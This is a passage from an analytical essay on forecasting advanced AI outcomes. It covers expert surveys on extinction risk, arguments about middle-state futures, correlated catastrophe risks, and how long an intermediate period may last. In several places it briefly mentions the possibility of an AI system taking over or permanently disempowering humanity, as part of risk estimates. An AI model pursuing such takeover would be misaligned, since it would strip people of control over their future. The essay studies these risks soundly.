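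Forecasters' dates for advanced AI also need caution. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of actual progress and found that both AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records in predicting world events, had expected slower progress. This is a reason to consider earlier dates, but it doesn't show whether the same people are too optimistic or too pessimistic about what happens afterwards.

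### Extreme outcomes and extreme value

Many forecasts are about how good the future will be, which is a different matter from whether it is settled. In *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction*, Lovre argues against a picture in which the future is either worth almost nothing or close to the best possible. He gives four reasons:

- Weaker AI systems will probably change the world, and make it more resilient, before any system can permanently disempower humanity.
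- AI may become superhuman at mathematics and science without becoming superhuman at everything else.
- Alignment may turn out to be fairly easy, but humanity probably won't use it to pursue extremely ambitious moral goals.
- People may find it easier to trade with AIs than others suppose.

The first, second and fourth reasons also make a middle state more likely to last, because they make it harder for one system to take over. The third does not, since a world that solved alignment could still lock in some modest set of values. Lovre expects a compromise between many stakeholders, much like the present. That compromise could stay open to revision or become permanent.

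MacAskill estimates, in the Forethought essay on path-dependence, that the variance in the future's value, meaning how widely the possible values are spread around their average, will fall by about a third this century. The same fall is compatible with different chances of lock-in, so his estimate also shouldn't be read as a one in three chance of it. The expected fall would be a third if there were a one in three chance that events this century settled everything and they otherwise left the future as open as before. It would also be a third if the future's value depended equally on three unrelated decisions and people were certain to settle one of them this century. The middle would have a two in three chance of surviving the century in the first case, but could survive for certain in the second. MacAskill attributes most of the fall to causes other than extinction or disempowerment by AI,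 so his figure isn't an estimate of those risks either.

AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, asks respondents to divide 100 per cent between five long-run effects of AI that can do everything people can, ranging from "extremely good" through "more or less neutral" to "extremely bad". Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* reproduces the wording. A permanent but mediocre dictatorship might count as neutral, and an open world with terrible wars might count as bad, so we can't tell from the answers how likely a middle state is.

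AI Impacts collected answers for its latest survey round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that a separate question about extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment drew a mean answer of 18.3 per cent and a median of 10 per cent. Both figures cover disempowerment as well as extinction, and the question as Portfolio words it has no date. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* describes a poll of 50 Nordic researchers and experts about a very similar outcome before 2050. Three mathematics professors put the risk at 60 to 80 per cent, while others thought it was low or that nobody knew enough to say.

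### When several risks share a cause

Estimating many separate dangers and multiplying the chances of escaping each one can give a badly wrong answer, as *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows. In that study, 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. They estimated that, if nothing changed, 18 of the risks each had a more than 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, such as over a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses.

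With a 10 per cent chance for each of the 18, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 per cent if they were independent, but only 10 per cent if a single cause would trigger all of them or none. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports that the researchers warn against combining their estimates into one figure, because the categories overlap and the scenarios may interact. Even a correct total would not be an exit rate, because most catastrophes of this size would leave the world in a middle state.

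Jurkovic's multiplication doesn't have this fault, because his second number is the chance of avoiding catastrophe given a particular kind of attempt. A forecaster can treat shared causes the same way, by estimating separate rates for worlds with and without the cause. A serious AI accident, for example, might kill many people but also lead to better rules. In the CFR survey, more than 70 per cent of respondents thought an accident would make AI governance more coherent, and 53 per cent thought a conflict between the United States and China would fragment it. A model that gives accidents, wars and treaties fixed, independent rates would leave out both effects.

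### Why the length of the middle matters for other risks

Even a middle state that is certain to end may last long enough to affect decisions about other dangers. Suppose some other catastrophe, such as a severe pandemic or a nuclear war, has a 1 per cent chance of happening each decade. The expected number of such catastrophes during the middle state is about 0.09 (9.4 × 0.01) if it lasts 94 years and about 0.01 if it lasts 11. A measure that halves the risk would therefore prevent, on average, more than eight times as many catastrophes in the longer middle state.

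However, the risk per decade may differ between the two cases. Jurkovic imagines intelligence officials telling their leaders that within three months a rival will have superintelligence and the means to disable their nuclear weapons. He thinks the tension could exceed the worst of the Cold War. If a short, frantic middle raised the risk of nuclear war to 9 per cent per decade, 11 years of it would carry slightly more risk than 94 years at 1 per cent per decade.

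The expected length of the intermediate period therefore affects which precautions are worth taking, as well as how much to spend on them. A network of vaccine factories that takes 15 years to build would be finished too late if the period lasted 11 years, but would protect people for 79 years if it lasted 94. A hotline between nuclear powers, which governments could set up within months, would be useful in either case.
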